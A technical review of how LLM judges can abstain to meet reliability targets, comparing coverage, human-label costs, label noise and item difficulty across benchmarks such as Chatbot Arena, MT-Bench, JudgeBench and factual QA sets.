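Self-consistency is a popular way to make a language model more accurate. The user samples several answers to the same question, takes the most common one, and treats its share of the vote as the confidence score. Badshah and colleagues used five samples per item and raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench from 73.8% to 84.3%.

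The confidence score had an AUROC of 0.413, which means wrong verdicts tended to have higher confidence than correct ones. AUROC was at or below chance in five of the six combinations of two judges and three test sets. Like the simulated votes, the score had only three possible values.

With a 10% error target, the self-consistent judge would probably have no usable coverage, because it is wrong on 15.7% of items and raising the threshold doesn't remove the mistakes. The version with bidirectional preference entropy is less accurate but still covers 24.6%. At a 20% target, the self-consistent judge can decide every item, while the other version covers about 80%. A judge can decide every item if its overall error rate is below the target, but with a stricter target, its coverage depends on how well its confidence scores rank correct decisions above mistakes.

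### Training a model to rank the verdicts

Several papers from 2026 try to raise coverage at a fixed target. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to produce the confidence score. The network learns from pairs of items, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't. Training penalizes the network unless it scores the first item higher by some margin. A wide margin separates the two groups more clearly but is harder to achieve on noisy data, so the procedure adjusts the margin during training.

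The inputs are the judge's probabilities under 155 prompts per item. As with ordinary simulated annotators, there are five sets of five example choices, one set per simulated annotator, but this method uses every non-empty subset of each set, which gives 31 prompts per annotator. Ordinary simulated annotators use five prompts per item, and bidirectional preference entropy uses two.

Jin and colleagues then ran Jung and colleagues' fixed-sequence test with a target of 85% agreement, 500 calibration items and 1,000 random splits. They used Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B as judges, in that order. One of the test sets was HH-RLHF, which contains human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

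| Test set | Coverage, simulated annotators | Coverage, trained score | Runs that met the target, simulated annotators | Runs that met the target, trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 38.4% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 56.4% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 47.6% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 36.9% | 46.9% | 51.6% |

The results on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena are the most useful, because both scores met the target in at least 90% of runs. The gain in coverage there is four to five points. However, the network needed about 3,000 training examples for each dataset, and these need human labels to show where the judge agreed with people. If people have to supply 3,000 new labels, a gain of 4.3 points saves that many only after about 70,000 items.

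The low success rates on the other two test sets are hard to explain by a score that ranks badly, which should reduce only coverage. Jin and colleagues argue that bad ranking can break the guarantee because error then doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls. But the fixed-sequence argument holds for any score, so even random scores should meet the target in about 90% of random splits, apart from some noise in the test sample. A success rate of 46.9% is far too low for that and suggests some other problem with the experiment, which makes the coverage figures for TL;DR and HH-RLHF hard to interpret.

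### Making a shortlist before choosing

When a judge has to pick the best of many answers, the probability it gives its top choice becomes a worse guide to whether people would agree, because the probabilities must add up to one and each extra candidate leaves less for the others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured this on TL;DR by raising the threshold in steps and checking how often a stricter threshold had lower agreement than a more lenient one. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and 34% with 20.

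Their method splits the decision into two steps:

1. The judge ranks the candidates, and the method keeps a shortlist of the top k. Calibration data determine how large k must be for the shortlist to contain the human choice at least 90% of the time.
2. The judge picks one answer from the shortlist if its lead over the runner-up is large enough. The fixed-sequence binomial test sets this threshold, with at most 10% error on items where the shortlist contains the human choice.

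Multiplying the two rates gives a target of 81% agreement (0.9 × 0.9). This combined guarantee needs the extra assumption that the shortlist doesn't miss the human choice more often on items where the judge is confident. Li and colleagues found that this roughly held on their data.

With ten candidates on TL;DR, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on only 58% of items when it never abstained. Under the 81% target, with the same kind of confidence score, using the shortlist instead of a single step raised coverage from 56% to 70% and the success rate from 76.4% to 96.8%. For the much smaller Llama-3-8B, coverage rose from 35% to 45%.

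These figures need replication because some of them are inconsistent with each other. For GPT-OSS-120B with a single step, the paper reports average agreement of 85% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across splits. With that average and spread, agreement can fall below 81% in at most about one split in six, even allowing for rounding, but the reported success rate implies that it did so in nearly one in four. A shortlist plausibly helps when there are many candidates, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The method offers little for ordinary pairwise comparison, where there is nothing to shortlist.

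### Combining several judges

A panel of judges can improve the ranking by averaging out its members' quirks. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,800 pairs of chatbot replies with new human labels. The conversations came from the datasets ESConv (emotional support), MSC (social chat over several sessions) and DREAM (dialogue comprehension).

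Their 10% target limits whole-dataset error, if people label the abstained pairs perfectly, so it is more lenient than the accepted-set target of Jung and colleagues or SCOPE. The calibration rule resembles SCOPE's:

- calibration errors ≤ α × (all calibration items + 1) − 1

With 300 calibration items, the limit is 29 errors, however many verdicts the panel accepts. If it accepts 150, nearly a fifth of them can be wrong. The average guarantee holds here because raising the threshold can only reduce the number of wrong accepted verdicts. Under SCOPE's target, though, a higher threshold can increase the error rate.

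The simplest panel runs the same model three times with different prompts and random seeds, and accepts a verdict when at least two runs are confident and agree.

| Dataset | Coverage, one judge | Coverage, three runs of one model | Accuracy with no abstention, one judge | Accuracy with no abstention, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 81.5% | 97.3% | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| MSC | 34.6% | 49.5% | 65.4% | 73.2% |
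| DREAM | 46.3% | 56.6% | 72.0% | 75.5% |

On ESConv, the panel's error without abstention was 11.3%, so it barely had to abstain to meet the target. On MSC, which is more informative, the panel's accuracy rose by about eight points and its AUROC rose from 0.692 to 0.798, so both contributed to the extra coverage. Accepted-set error there works out to about 20% for the panel and 30% for the single judge, so neither would come close to a 10% accepted-set target at this coverage. The averages come from only five random splits of a few hundred pairs per dataset, so small differences mean little.

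Panels of different models are harder to calibrate because the models use different ranges of confidence. On the paper's scale, the right threshold might be 0.05 for one model and 0.20 for another. A shared threshold of 0.20 would make the first model abstain almost every time. Giving each model its own threshold and then having them vote doesn't work either. On MSC, this produced 67.0% coverage but 13.9% error, because each threshold was calibrated for a model working alone.

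Cheng and colleagues' method, MC³, first finds a separate threshold for each model but keeps only the ratios between them. It then scales all the thresholds up or down together until the panel's joint vote meets the target on the calibration set. On MSC, this raised coverage to 46.2%, from 39.6% when the models' scores were averaged and 36.4% when they voted with a shared threshold. Three runs of a single model still had slightly higher coverage, at 49.5%, so using a more varied panel does not always increase coverage.

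## How coverage falls as the target gets stricter

The same AI judge with the same confidence scores can require no human labels at one reliability target and almost complete human labeling at another. Two published series of measurements, one on Chatbot Arena and one on MT-Bench, show how quickly coverage falls as the target gets stricter.

### Five targets on Chatbot Arena

Jung and colleagues ran their sequence of three judges on Chatbot Arena with targets from 70% to 90% agreement. They divided the chatbots into two groups and took the calibration pairs from one and the test pairs from the other. This is much like calibrating on existing models and then evaluating a new one, as a developer might. The first three columns show their results, averaged over 1,000 random splits. The last column is calculated from coverage and excludes the 500 calibration labels.

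| Target agreement | Measured agreement | Coverage | Human labels per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100% | 0 |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 86 |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 279 |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 446 |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 682 |

Each target held in more than 90% of splits, even though the theory doesn't cover a change of chatbots between calibration and testing. But the change reduced coverage. Coverage at the 85% target was 63.2% when calibration and test pairs came from the same chatbots, so switching to new chatbots added about 78 human labels per 1,000 items.

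The 86 human labels at the 75% target were probably avoidable, because GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of Chatbot Arena pairs without abstaining. In the sequence, GPT-4 judges only the harder pairs that the two cheaper judges left undecided, and it has to reach 75% agreement on those pairs alone. The sequence saves API fees at this target but requires some human labeling.

### What the judge would have gotten right

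Coverage multiplied by measured agreement gives the number of accepted verdicts that match the human label. At the 85% target, the judges accept 554 verdicts per 1,000 items, and about 472 match. At the 90% target, they accept 318, and about 287 match. Raising the target from 85% to 90% removes 236 verdicts, of which about 185, or 79%, match the human label.

| Change in target | Verdicts given up per 1,000 items | Estimated agreement on those verdicts |
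|---|---|---|
| 70% to 75% | 86 | 53% |
| 75% to 80% | 193 | 55% |
| 80% to 85% | 167 | 66% |
| 85% to 90% | 236 | 79% |

In the first two steps, the judges did little better than chance on the pairs they stopped labeling, so almost nothing of value was lost. In the last step, people have to label 236 pairs, about four in five of which the judges would have labeled correctly.

Coverage falls because the target limits the average error rate across the verdicts the judge gives. A verdict with a 21% chance of being wrong is usually right, but adding many such verdicts to a set with a 10% error rate pushes the set over its limit. The judge then has to abstain on all of them because it can't separate the wrong ones from the right ones.

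These estimates are approximate because they come from averages over splits, not from individual items. They also assume that a stricter target doesn't change the verdict on any pair the judges still decide. With three judges that isn't quite true, because some pairs pass from Mistral-7B to GPT-4, which may decide them differently. If GPT-4 corrects some of Mistral's mistakes, the judges' original agreement on the pairs they no longer decide was somewhat higher than the table shows.

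### Error limits from 25% down to 5%

Badshah and colleagues measured SCOPE's coverage on MT-Bench at five limits on accepted-set error. The label counts again follow from coverage.

| Error limit | Coverage, Qwen2.5-7B | Human labels per 1,000 items | Coverage, Llama-3.1-70B | Human labels per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.1% | 9 | 100% | 0 |
| 20% | 80.2% | 198 | 95.0% | 50 |
| 15% | 55.6% | 444 | 79.0% | 210 |
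| 10% | 24.6% | 754 | 54.3% | 457 |
| 5% | 1.8% | 982 | 7.2% | 928 |

At the 25% error limit, the judges rarely need to abstain, since Llama is wrong on 23.3% of all items and Qwen on 26.2%. At the 5% limit, people have to label almost everything. On Chatbot Arena, Qwen's coverage falls similarly, from 99.8% at the 25% limit to 5.2% at the 5% limit.

Replacing Qwen with the larger model, Llama, saves 297 human labels per 1,000 items at a 10% limit, compared with 9 at a 25% limit and 54 at a 5% limit. A user with a very lenient or very strict target therefore has much less reason to pay for Llama.

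The last step, from a 10% limit to 5%, is especially wasteful for Llama. At 10%, it accepts 543 verdicts, about 53 of them wrong. At 5%, it gives up 471 of those verdicts, and people have to label the items instead. Even if all 53 errors were among the 471, the judge would have been right on 89% of them.

### When the most confident verdicts miss the target

Raising the confidence threshold lowers the error rate only if the verdicts it removes are wrong more often than the ones it keeps. If a judge is wrong on 6% of even its most confident verdicts, no threshold can meet a 5% error limit, and people have to label everything.

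Coverage can also reach zero because a stricter limit requires more evidence. With δ at 0.1, the binomial test needs 45 accepted calibration items without an error to pass a 5% limit, about twice as many as at 10%. In a calibration set of 500, a threshold that accepts fewer than 9% of items therefore can't pass at 5%, even if every verdict is correct. SCOPE's condition needs 20 error-free items at a 5% limit, which is 2% of the 1,000 calibration items in the MT-Bench experiment. Qwen's average coverage of 1.8% is below that, so SCOPE must have found no valid threshold in some splits.

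Some judges go from almost no coverage to almost full coverage between neighboring limits. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* tests judges that can search the web before they abstain, and takes its labels from reference answers. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* reports these results for three judges of answers by Qwen3-8B:

| Judge | Coverage, 5% limit | Coverage, 10% limit | Coverage, 15% limit |
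|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 1% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 87% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 89% | 100% |

Jumps this large would be expected if the error rate hardly depends on the confidence threshold. Ignoring the statistical margin, a judge that is wrong 8% of the time at every confidence level can decide no items under a 5% error limit and all of them under a 10% limit. For the smallest judge here, relaxing the limit from 10% to 15% saves 900 human labels per 1,000 items, so coverage is worth measuring at several limits before choosing one.

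More recent judges can meet a 5% error limit on some data. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each label but no explanation. When JEV is unsure, the system in the paper passes the item to a stronger AI judge rather than a person, but the confidence figures are still informative. On RewardBench, JEV's confidence was at least 0.9 on 77% of pairs, and it was wrong on 2.1% of those. GPT-6 was wrong on 3.5% of its verdicts in the same confidence range.

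On the harder pairs of JudgeBench, JEV erred in 6.5% of its verdicts at the same confidence, and GPT-6 in 2.0%. JEV would need a higher threshold there to meet a 5% limit, although its error rate is based on only nine errors in 138 verdicts.

The judges in the Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench series are much older than GPT-6, so current models would probably have higher coverage on those sets too. The gain is harder to predict for preferences than for correctness, because a better judge can't remove disagreement among the human labelers.

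### How noisy labels lower coverage

Suppose that a random share e of the calibration labels are wrong, that there are only two possible answers, and that the judge's true error on the accepted items is r. A verdict then looks wrong in two cases:

- The verdict is wrong and the label is right, which has probability r(1 − e).
- The verdict is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − r)e.

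Adding the two gives

- measured error = r(1 − 2e) + e

To keep measured error within a limit α when the noise rate is e, the judge's true error can be at most (α − e) / (1 − 2e). With a 10% limit and 5% noise, this maximum is 0.05 / 0.90, or about 5.6%. With the same limit and 10% noise, it is zero, so even a perfect judge would only just meet the limit, with no room for a statistical margin.

The experiment in which Badshah and colleagues flipped calibration labels at random fits this formula well. These are the MT-Bench results at a 10% limit, with true error measured against clean labels:

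| Judge | Coverage, no flipped labels | Coverage, 5% flipped | True error, 5% flipped | Coverage, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.8% | 5.9% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.6% | 46.7% | 5.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.6% | 23.0% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.8% | 14.7% | 5.3% | 2.2% |

With 5% of labels flipped, true error was between 4.6% and 5.6% for all four judges on all three benchmarks, close to the predicted ceiling of 5.6%. With 10% flipped, some coverage remained, presumably because in some splits few of the flips affected the judge's most confident verdicts. With 20% flipped, no judge decided more than 0.4% of items on any benchmark.

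In effect, 5% noise turns a 10% limit into a 5.6% limit, and the loss of coverage depends on how much the judge can still cover at the stricter limit. Llama covered 7.2% of MT-Bench at a true 5% limit, so coverage of 14.7% at roughly 5.6% is about what one would expect.

By the same reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B should cover nearly half of MT-Bench at a true 5.6% limit, about three times as much as Llama. At 10%, Llama covers slightly more. A user who compares judges at a 10% limit could therefore pick the one that covers less at a stricter limit.

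Benchmark labels can contain this much noise without any deliberate flipping. In one HaluEval task, the judge decides whether the evidence supports an answer. Li and colleagues had a team member review a sample of 240 answers, without seeing the labels or verdicts, and check every answer that JEV or GPT-6 seemed to get wrong. After this review, GPT-6's error count fell from 32 to 4.

GPT-6 was wrong on 13.3% of the sample when scored against the original labels, so it would have had to abstain on some answers to meet a 10% error limit. With the corrected labels, its error rate fell to 1.7% and it could have decided every answer. The corrected error rates may be slightly too low for both judges, because the review mostly skipped answers where they agreed with the original label and so could have missed mistakes shared by the judges and that label.

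People agreed with each other 81% of the time on MT-Bench, which gives a rough estimate of the noise in preference labels. If each labeler independently departs from the majority view at the same rate e, then 1 − 2e(1 − e) = 0.81, and e is about 10.6%. A judge that always chose the answer most people prefer would then differ from a single person's label on more than 10% of items. It could meet a 10% limit on disagreement only by abstaining on some items, which works because people's disagreements are concentrated in particular pairs.

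More labels per calibration item would help. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three labelers is wrong only about 3% of the time, which raises the true error allowed under a 10% limit from zero to about 7%. The real benefit is probably smaller, since labelers tend to be unsure about the same pairs. Still, getting two extra labels on each of 500 calibration items adds only 1,000 labels. In the experiment above, 5% noise lowered Llama's coverage by 40 points, which means 4,000 more human labels on a batch of 10,000 items.

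Random label noise causes extra abstentions rather than extra errors. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) argues that this is typical of a broader family of calibration methods, though adversarial noise can be an exception. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) also reports that its method's performance declines only gradually as label noise increases, when models answer multiple-choice questions.

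Mistakes that people share with the judge are more dangerous. Suppose a judge is wrong on 15 of 100 accepted verdicts because it favors longer answers, and hurried labelers make the same mistake on 6 of those 15. The measured error is then 9%, so the threshold passes a 10% limit that it should fail. The problem would not show up in the calibration data, so a user worried about it needs more careful labelers.

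### Choosing a target from the labels it costs

Researchers mostly test round-number targets such as 90%, but a user who can estimate the cost of a wrong verdict can choose a better threshold. Under Chow's rule, the judge should abstain when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of abstaining. If a wrong verdict costs as much as four human labels, people should label every item that the judge has more than a 25% chance of getting wrong.

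That 25% applies to each item separately, while a reliability target applies to the average over all accepted items. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that both approaches lead to accepting the items whose own risk of error is below some cutoff, and that the cutoff is never below the average target. A 10% target therefore usually means accepting some verdicts with well over a 10% risk of error.

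The Chatbot Arena series gives a rough price for each step, if people label the escalated items correctly:

| Change in target | Extra human labels per 1,000 items | Judge errors removed | Labels per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 75% | 86 | 40 | 2.1 |
| 75% to 80% | 193 | 87 | 2.2 |
| 80% to 85% | 167 | 56 | 3.0 |
| 85% to 90% | 236 | 50 | 4.7 |

If avoiding a wrong verdict is worth four human labels, the user should stop at 85%, because the next step requires 4.7 labels for each error it removes. If it is worth ten labels, the user should go to 90%, and possibly higher. For Llama on MT-Bench, tightening the limit from 10% to 5% requires about nine labels per error removed. All of these figures are higher if people also mislabel some of the escalated items.

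The number of human labels worth collecting to prevent one error varies a lot between uses. In a leaderboard that averages thousands of comparisons, random errors partly cancel out, so preventing one may justify no more than one or two extra labels. Preventing an error could justify dozens when the label decides whether a harmful answer passes a safety check.

Counting errors in the calibration set is safer than skipping the target and applying Chow's rule directly to the judge's confidence scores, for example by accepting any verdict with a score above 0.75. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the rule is not appropriate when the scores are only estimates, and AI judges tend to be overconfident. To count errors, the user can sort the calibration items by confidence, take the band between two candidate thresholds and divide the number of items in it by the number of errors. With 500 calibration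 items, the band between the 85% and 90% targets would contain about 118 items and 25 errors, enough to estimate that the looser target saves roughly four to six labels per additional error.

Users who have a fixed labeling budget but no clear idea of how much harm an error does can set coverage first and accept the resulting agreement. Franc and colleagues show that this approach leads to the same kind of cutoff. A budget of 300 labels per 1,000 items requires at least 70% coverage, which corresponds to about 81% agreement in the Chatbot Arena series.

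Comparing several targets on the calibration set weakens the guarantee somewhat, as testing many thresholds does. To choose among five targets afterward and still have 90% confidence in the result, a user can split δ and run each test at 0.02 instead of 0.1, which slightly reduces coverage at every target. The user can also choose the target on one labeled sample and set the threshold on another.

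## How coverage falls as items get harder

With error on accepted items limited to 10%, Qwen2.5-14B can decide 89% of the pairs in RewardBench but only 11% of those in JudgeBench. Some hard items are beyond the judge's ability, and a better judge or a web search may make it possible to decide them. A better judge can do little to help with items on which people disagree.

### Four benchmarks at a 10% limit

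Badshah and colleagues ran SCOPE with the same 10% limit on each benchmark, using only the two smaller judges on JudgeBench.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 59.4% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% | 46.6% | 55.1% | 58.3% |
| MT-Bench | 24.6% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 54.3% |
| JudgeBench | 2.3% | 11.4% | – | – |

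With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, people would have to label 108 items per 1,000 on RewardBench, about 500 on Chatbot Arena or MT-Bench, and 886 on JudgeBench.

Coverage is high on RewardBench because the stronger judges rarely need to abstain there. Qwen2.5-32B gets 10.6% of all RewardBench pairs wrong, so it only has to drop a few doubtful verdicts to meet the limit. Skywork-Critic gets 9.6% wrong and covers 99.6%. On JudgeBench, the two Qwen judges get 58% and 60% of pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing.

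The JudgeBench figures are rough. Badshah and colleagues describe samples of 2,000 items, but JudgeBench has only a few hundred pairs, so the calibration sets were probably small. Qwen2.5-7B's coverage averaged 2.3% with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, which suggests it abstained on every item in many of the splits.

Auto-J was hard even for GPT-4, which agreed with the human label on only 63.2% of items when it never abstained. At a target of 80% agreement, Jung and colleagues' sequence of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 covered 42.6% of the items. On Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4's overall agreement was about 78%, the same three judges covered 77.6% at that target.

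Jung and colleagues suspect that Auto-J's "tie" label explains the low agreement. The chat prompt printed in their paper offers only A and B. If the judges used that prompt on Auto-J, they got every tied item wrong regardless of their ability. Some items would then need human labels only because the prompt lacks a tie option, which is easy to add.

Difficulty also matters when a user applies one threshold to several kinds of items, because a threshold that suits hard items is needlessly strict for easy ones. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated Qwen2.5-32B on MT-Bench and then ran it on RewardBench, it covered 67.4% of items with 3.5% error. With a threshold calibrated on RewardBench, it covered 98.2%. Using the MT-Bench threshold would therefore require 308 more human labels per 1,000 items.

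### Factual questions from two answering models

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a study from August 2026, varies the questions, the judge and the model that wrote the answers. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B each answered 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, PopQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA (whose questions require several facts). Four judges then marked the answers correct or incorrect without seeing a reference answer. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, rather than people, produced the labels by comparing each answer with the reference. Coverage here therefore depends on agreement with that model's reading of the answer key.

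A judge first decides from memory. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web for the question, reads the top three results and judges again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. The table shows coverage at a 20% error limit, first from memory alone and then with the option to search.

| Answers by | Questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 47% → 91% | 59% → 100% | 87% → 100% | 77% → 100% |
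| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 4% → 100% | 3% → 100% | 15% → 100% | 21% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0% → 14% | 5% → 74% | 35% → 86% | 40% → 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | Natural Questions | 1% → 14% | 7% → 82% | 14% → 81% | 22% → 83% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | TriviaQA | 67% → 98% | 82% → 99% | 84% → 100% | 48% → 86% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | PopQA | 5% → 35% | 8% → 48% | 15% → 77% | 12% → 77% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 9% → 34% | 27% → 47% | 24% → 53% | 2% → 27% |
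| Llama-3.1-70B | Natural Questions | 7% → 32% | 22% → 47% | 12% → 51% | 2% → 32% |

When judges could use search, answers from Llama-3.1-70B were usually harder to judge than those from the weaker Qwen3-8B, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are more plausible and harder to catch with a quick search. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, coverage fell from 86% to 53% on HotpotQA and from 81% to 51% on Natural Questions. On PopQA, the judges were wrong on 12% to 16% of Qwen3-8B's answers, which is under the limit, so they could decide all of them. They were wrong on 23% to 25% of Llama's answers and had to abstain on many.

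Qwen3-4B was an exception. With search, it covered more of Llama's answers than of the weaker model's on every set except PopQA. Without search, both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B covered more of Llama's answers on all four sets. These judges probably accept too many answers, which would make them right more often when most answers are correct, even if they are no better at spotting mistakes. Without search, Qwen3-8B was right on only 44% of the weaker model's PopQA answers, which is worse than guessing.

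When evaluators test a series of improving models, the judge's coverage can rise or fall. A judge that covers most of this year's answers may cover far fewer of next year's.

### What the web search added

Search helped most where judges knew little. With search, Qwen3-8B's coverage of its own answers to Natural Questions rose from 7% to 82%, and its accuracy in judging them rose from 54% to 79%. Without a statistical margin, 80% accuracy would have been enough for it to decide every item.

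However, much of the gain may come from the prompt. The study includes two controls without any evidence: one asks the judge to check its own verdict, and the other uses the search prompt but leaves the results blank. These are the coverage figures for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers at a 20% limit:

| Setup | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 59% | 5% |
| Memory, then a check of its own verdict | 60% | 7% |
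| Search prompt with no results | 83% | 57% |
| Search prompt with results | 100% | 74% |

On HotpotQA, the blank search prompt produced 52 of the 69 points gained. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the different instructions, not from the retrieved evidence, which the paper credits. The memory prompt contains one worked example, in which the answer is correct, and the search prompt has none. That example may have encouraged the judge to accept answers. If so, a better prompt could save a lot of human labeling without any search.

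Search did little for Qwen3-4B on the two hardest sets, where the judge still abstained on 86% of Qwen3-8B's answers. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, its uncertainty rose after the search on 14% of PopQA items and 29% of HotpotQA items. The study traces the remaining mistakes to off-topic results, results that lack the deciding fact, judges that misread good evidence, and labels that wrongly mark an answer as different from the reference. When Qwen3-8B judged Llama's PopQA answers, reading nine results instead of three lowered its coverage from 48% to 36%.

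Search results also change over time, but this had little effect in a test on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The researchers repeated the searches about three months later and kept the old thresholds. By the study's measure of overlap, more than half of the top-three pages had changed, yet coverage at the 20% error limit moved by at most two percentage points and the error stayed within the limit.

The guarantee behind the 82% figure is weaker than it seems, because the binomial bound holds only for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the method tries many pairs and keeps the one with the highest coverage. Correcting for this search lowers coverage from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions, from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, and only from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA. The correction is very conservative, and measured error stayed within the limit without it, so the coverage available on Natural Questions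 under a proper guarantee is probably much closer to 82% than to 5%.

Any statistical margin reduces coverage more on hard items, because the judge's error is already close to the limit. Hard items also need more calibration labels. With a 15% error limit, cutting the calibration set from 1,000 items to 200 lowered Qwen3-8B's coverage from 91% to 81% on TriviaQA and from 49% to 25% on HotpotQA.

### Why low accuracy doesn't determine coverage

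A judge can cover less of the set on which it is more accurate, so accuracy is an imperfect measure of how hard a set is for it. Qwen2.5-14B was right on 79.0% of Chatbot Arena pairs and 76.6% of MT-Bench pairs, but it covered 46.6% of Chatbot Arena and 50.4% of MT-Bench. Its confidence scores were better at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones on MT-Bench, with an AUROC of 0.777 against 0.744 on Chatbot Arena.

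The gap is larger on the factual questions. With search, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B were each right on 77% of Llama's PopQA answers. At the 20% limit, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B covered 77%, while Qwen3-8B covered 48%.

Coverage depends on whether a hard set contains items that the judge finds easy, and on whether its confidence score can pick them out. Three imaginary judges, each right on 60% of items, could have very different coverage at a 10% error limit, ignoring the statistical margin:

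- If the judge has a 60% chance of being right on every item, it can't decide any.
- If it is always right on a fifth of the items, guesses on the rest and can tell the two groups apart, it can decide 25%. It accepts the easy fifth plus a few guesses.
- If its confidence score places every correct verdict above every wrong one, it can decide 67%.

Qwen2.5-14B's JudgeBench result, 11.4% coverage at 60.4% accuracy, lies between the first two cases. Its AUROC there was 0.597, not much better than random.

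A better score can greatly increase coverage on a hard set. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* also tested a score from a small add-on to the judge, which is trained on the calibration set to predict when a verdict is wrong. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, this raised coverage from 4% to 44% at a 10% limit and from 74% to 95% at a 20% limit, without extra labels.

Poor labels can lower coverage. When answers had to match the reference text exactly rather than just in meaning, Qwen3-14B's coverage of Natural Questions at a 15% limit fell from 56% to zero, because the stricter check marked many good answers as wrong. If a judge's coverage is surprisingly low, it makes sense to check the labels before paying for a stronger judge.

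### Items beyond the judge and items that divide people

JudgeBench pairs and factual questions have correct answers, so unless the label is wrong, an item is hard because the judge has trouble identifying the correct answer. Preference data also contain pairs where people disagree about which response is better.

Jung and colleagues had 600 Chatbot Arena pairs relabeled. At a 90% target, 81.5% of labelers sided with the majority on pairs where the judges abstained, compared with 90.2% on pairs the judges decided. The judges did not seem to rely on superficial features when abstaining, since both sets of pairs had similar differences in answer length and similar word overlap.

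The 81.5% is lower than it sounds, because labelers who chose at random would still side with the majority 69% to 75% of the time in groups of three to five. If every pair had three labelers, the two averages would mean that all three agreed on 71% of the decided pairs and 44% of the abstained ones, compared with 25% if they chose at random. The abstained pairs therefore include many on which people had a clear preference that a better judge might have recognized, as well as others that are close calls for anyone.

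The same figures give a rough estimate of how much a better judge could improve agreement. A judge that always picked the answer most people prefer would match one person's label on about 90% of the pairs the judges decided and 82% of those on which they abstained. Coverage at this target was about 32% when the judges faced new chatbots, so the perfect judge's overall agreement would be about 84%. GPT-4's was about 78%. On this estimate, a perfect judge would remove only about six of GPT-4's 22 points of disagreement and would still have to abstain to meet a 90% target. The true ceiling could be lower, because each labeler's own vote counts toward the majority and the study's labelers had passed a qualification test.

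SCOPE's results are consistent with this. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-32B added 39 points of coverage on RewardBench, where many pairs differ in something checkable, but only 12 points on Chatbot Arena. Part of the gap arises because the larger judge's overall error on RewardBench is close to the limit.

Items that are hard because models lack ability should get easier as models improve. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-6 made so few mistakes in its confident JudgeBench verdicts that its coverage at a 10% error limit should be well above Qwen2.5-14B's 11.4%.

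Users can find out which problem they have by asking three people to label a small sample of the items the judge abstained on. If the three mostly agree, a stronger judge, a search tool or a better prompt is worth trying. If they often disagree, the money is probably better spent on clearer labeling instructions or more labelers per item, and users may have to accept a lower reliability target.

### Expert judgment of research proposals

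Expert judgment can be hard in both ways. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each prompt. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. No judge could reach 90% agreement on many pairs like these, and escalating them would not help much, since another researcher's label would match the first little more often than chance. Transcripts of the discussions show that in 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. Other disagreements were harder to settle, such as those over how well a technique would work (23%) or how to weigh importance,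 tractability and novelty (21%).

The benchmark therefore keeps only the 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

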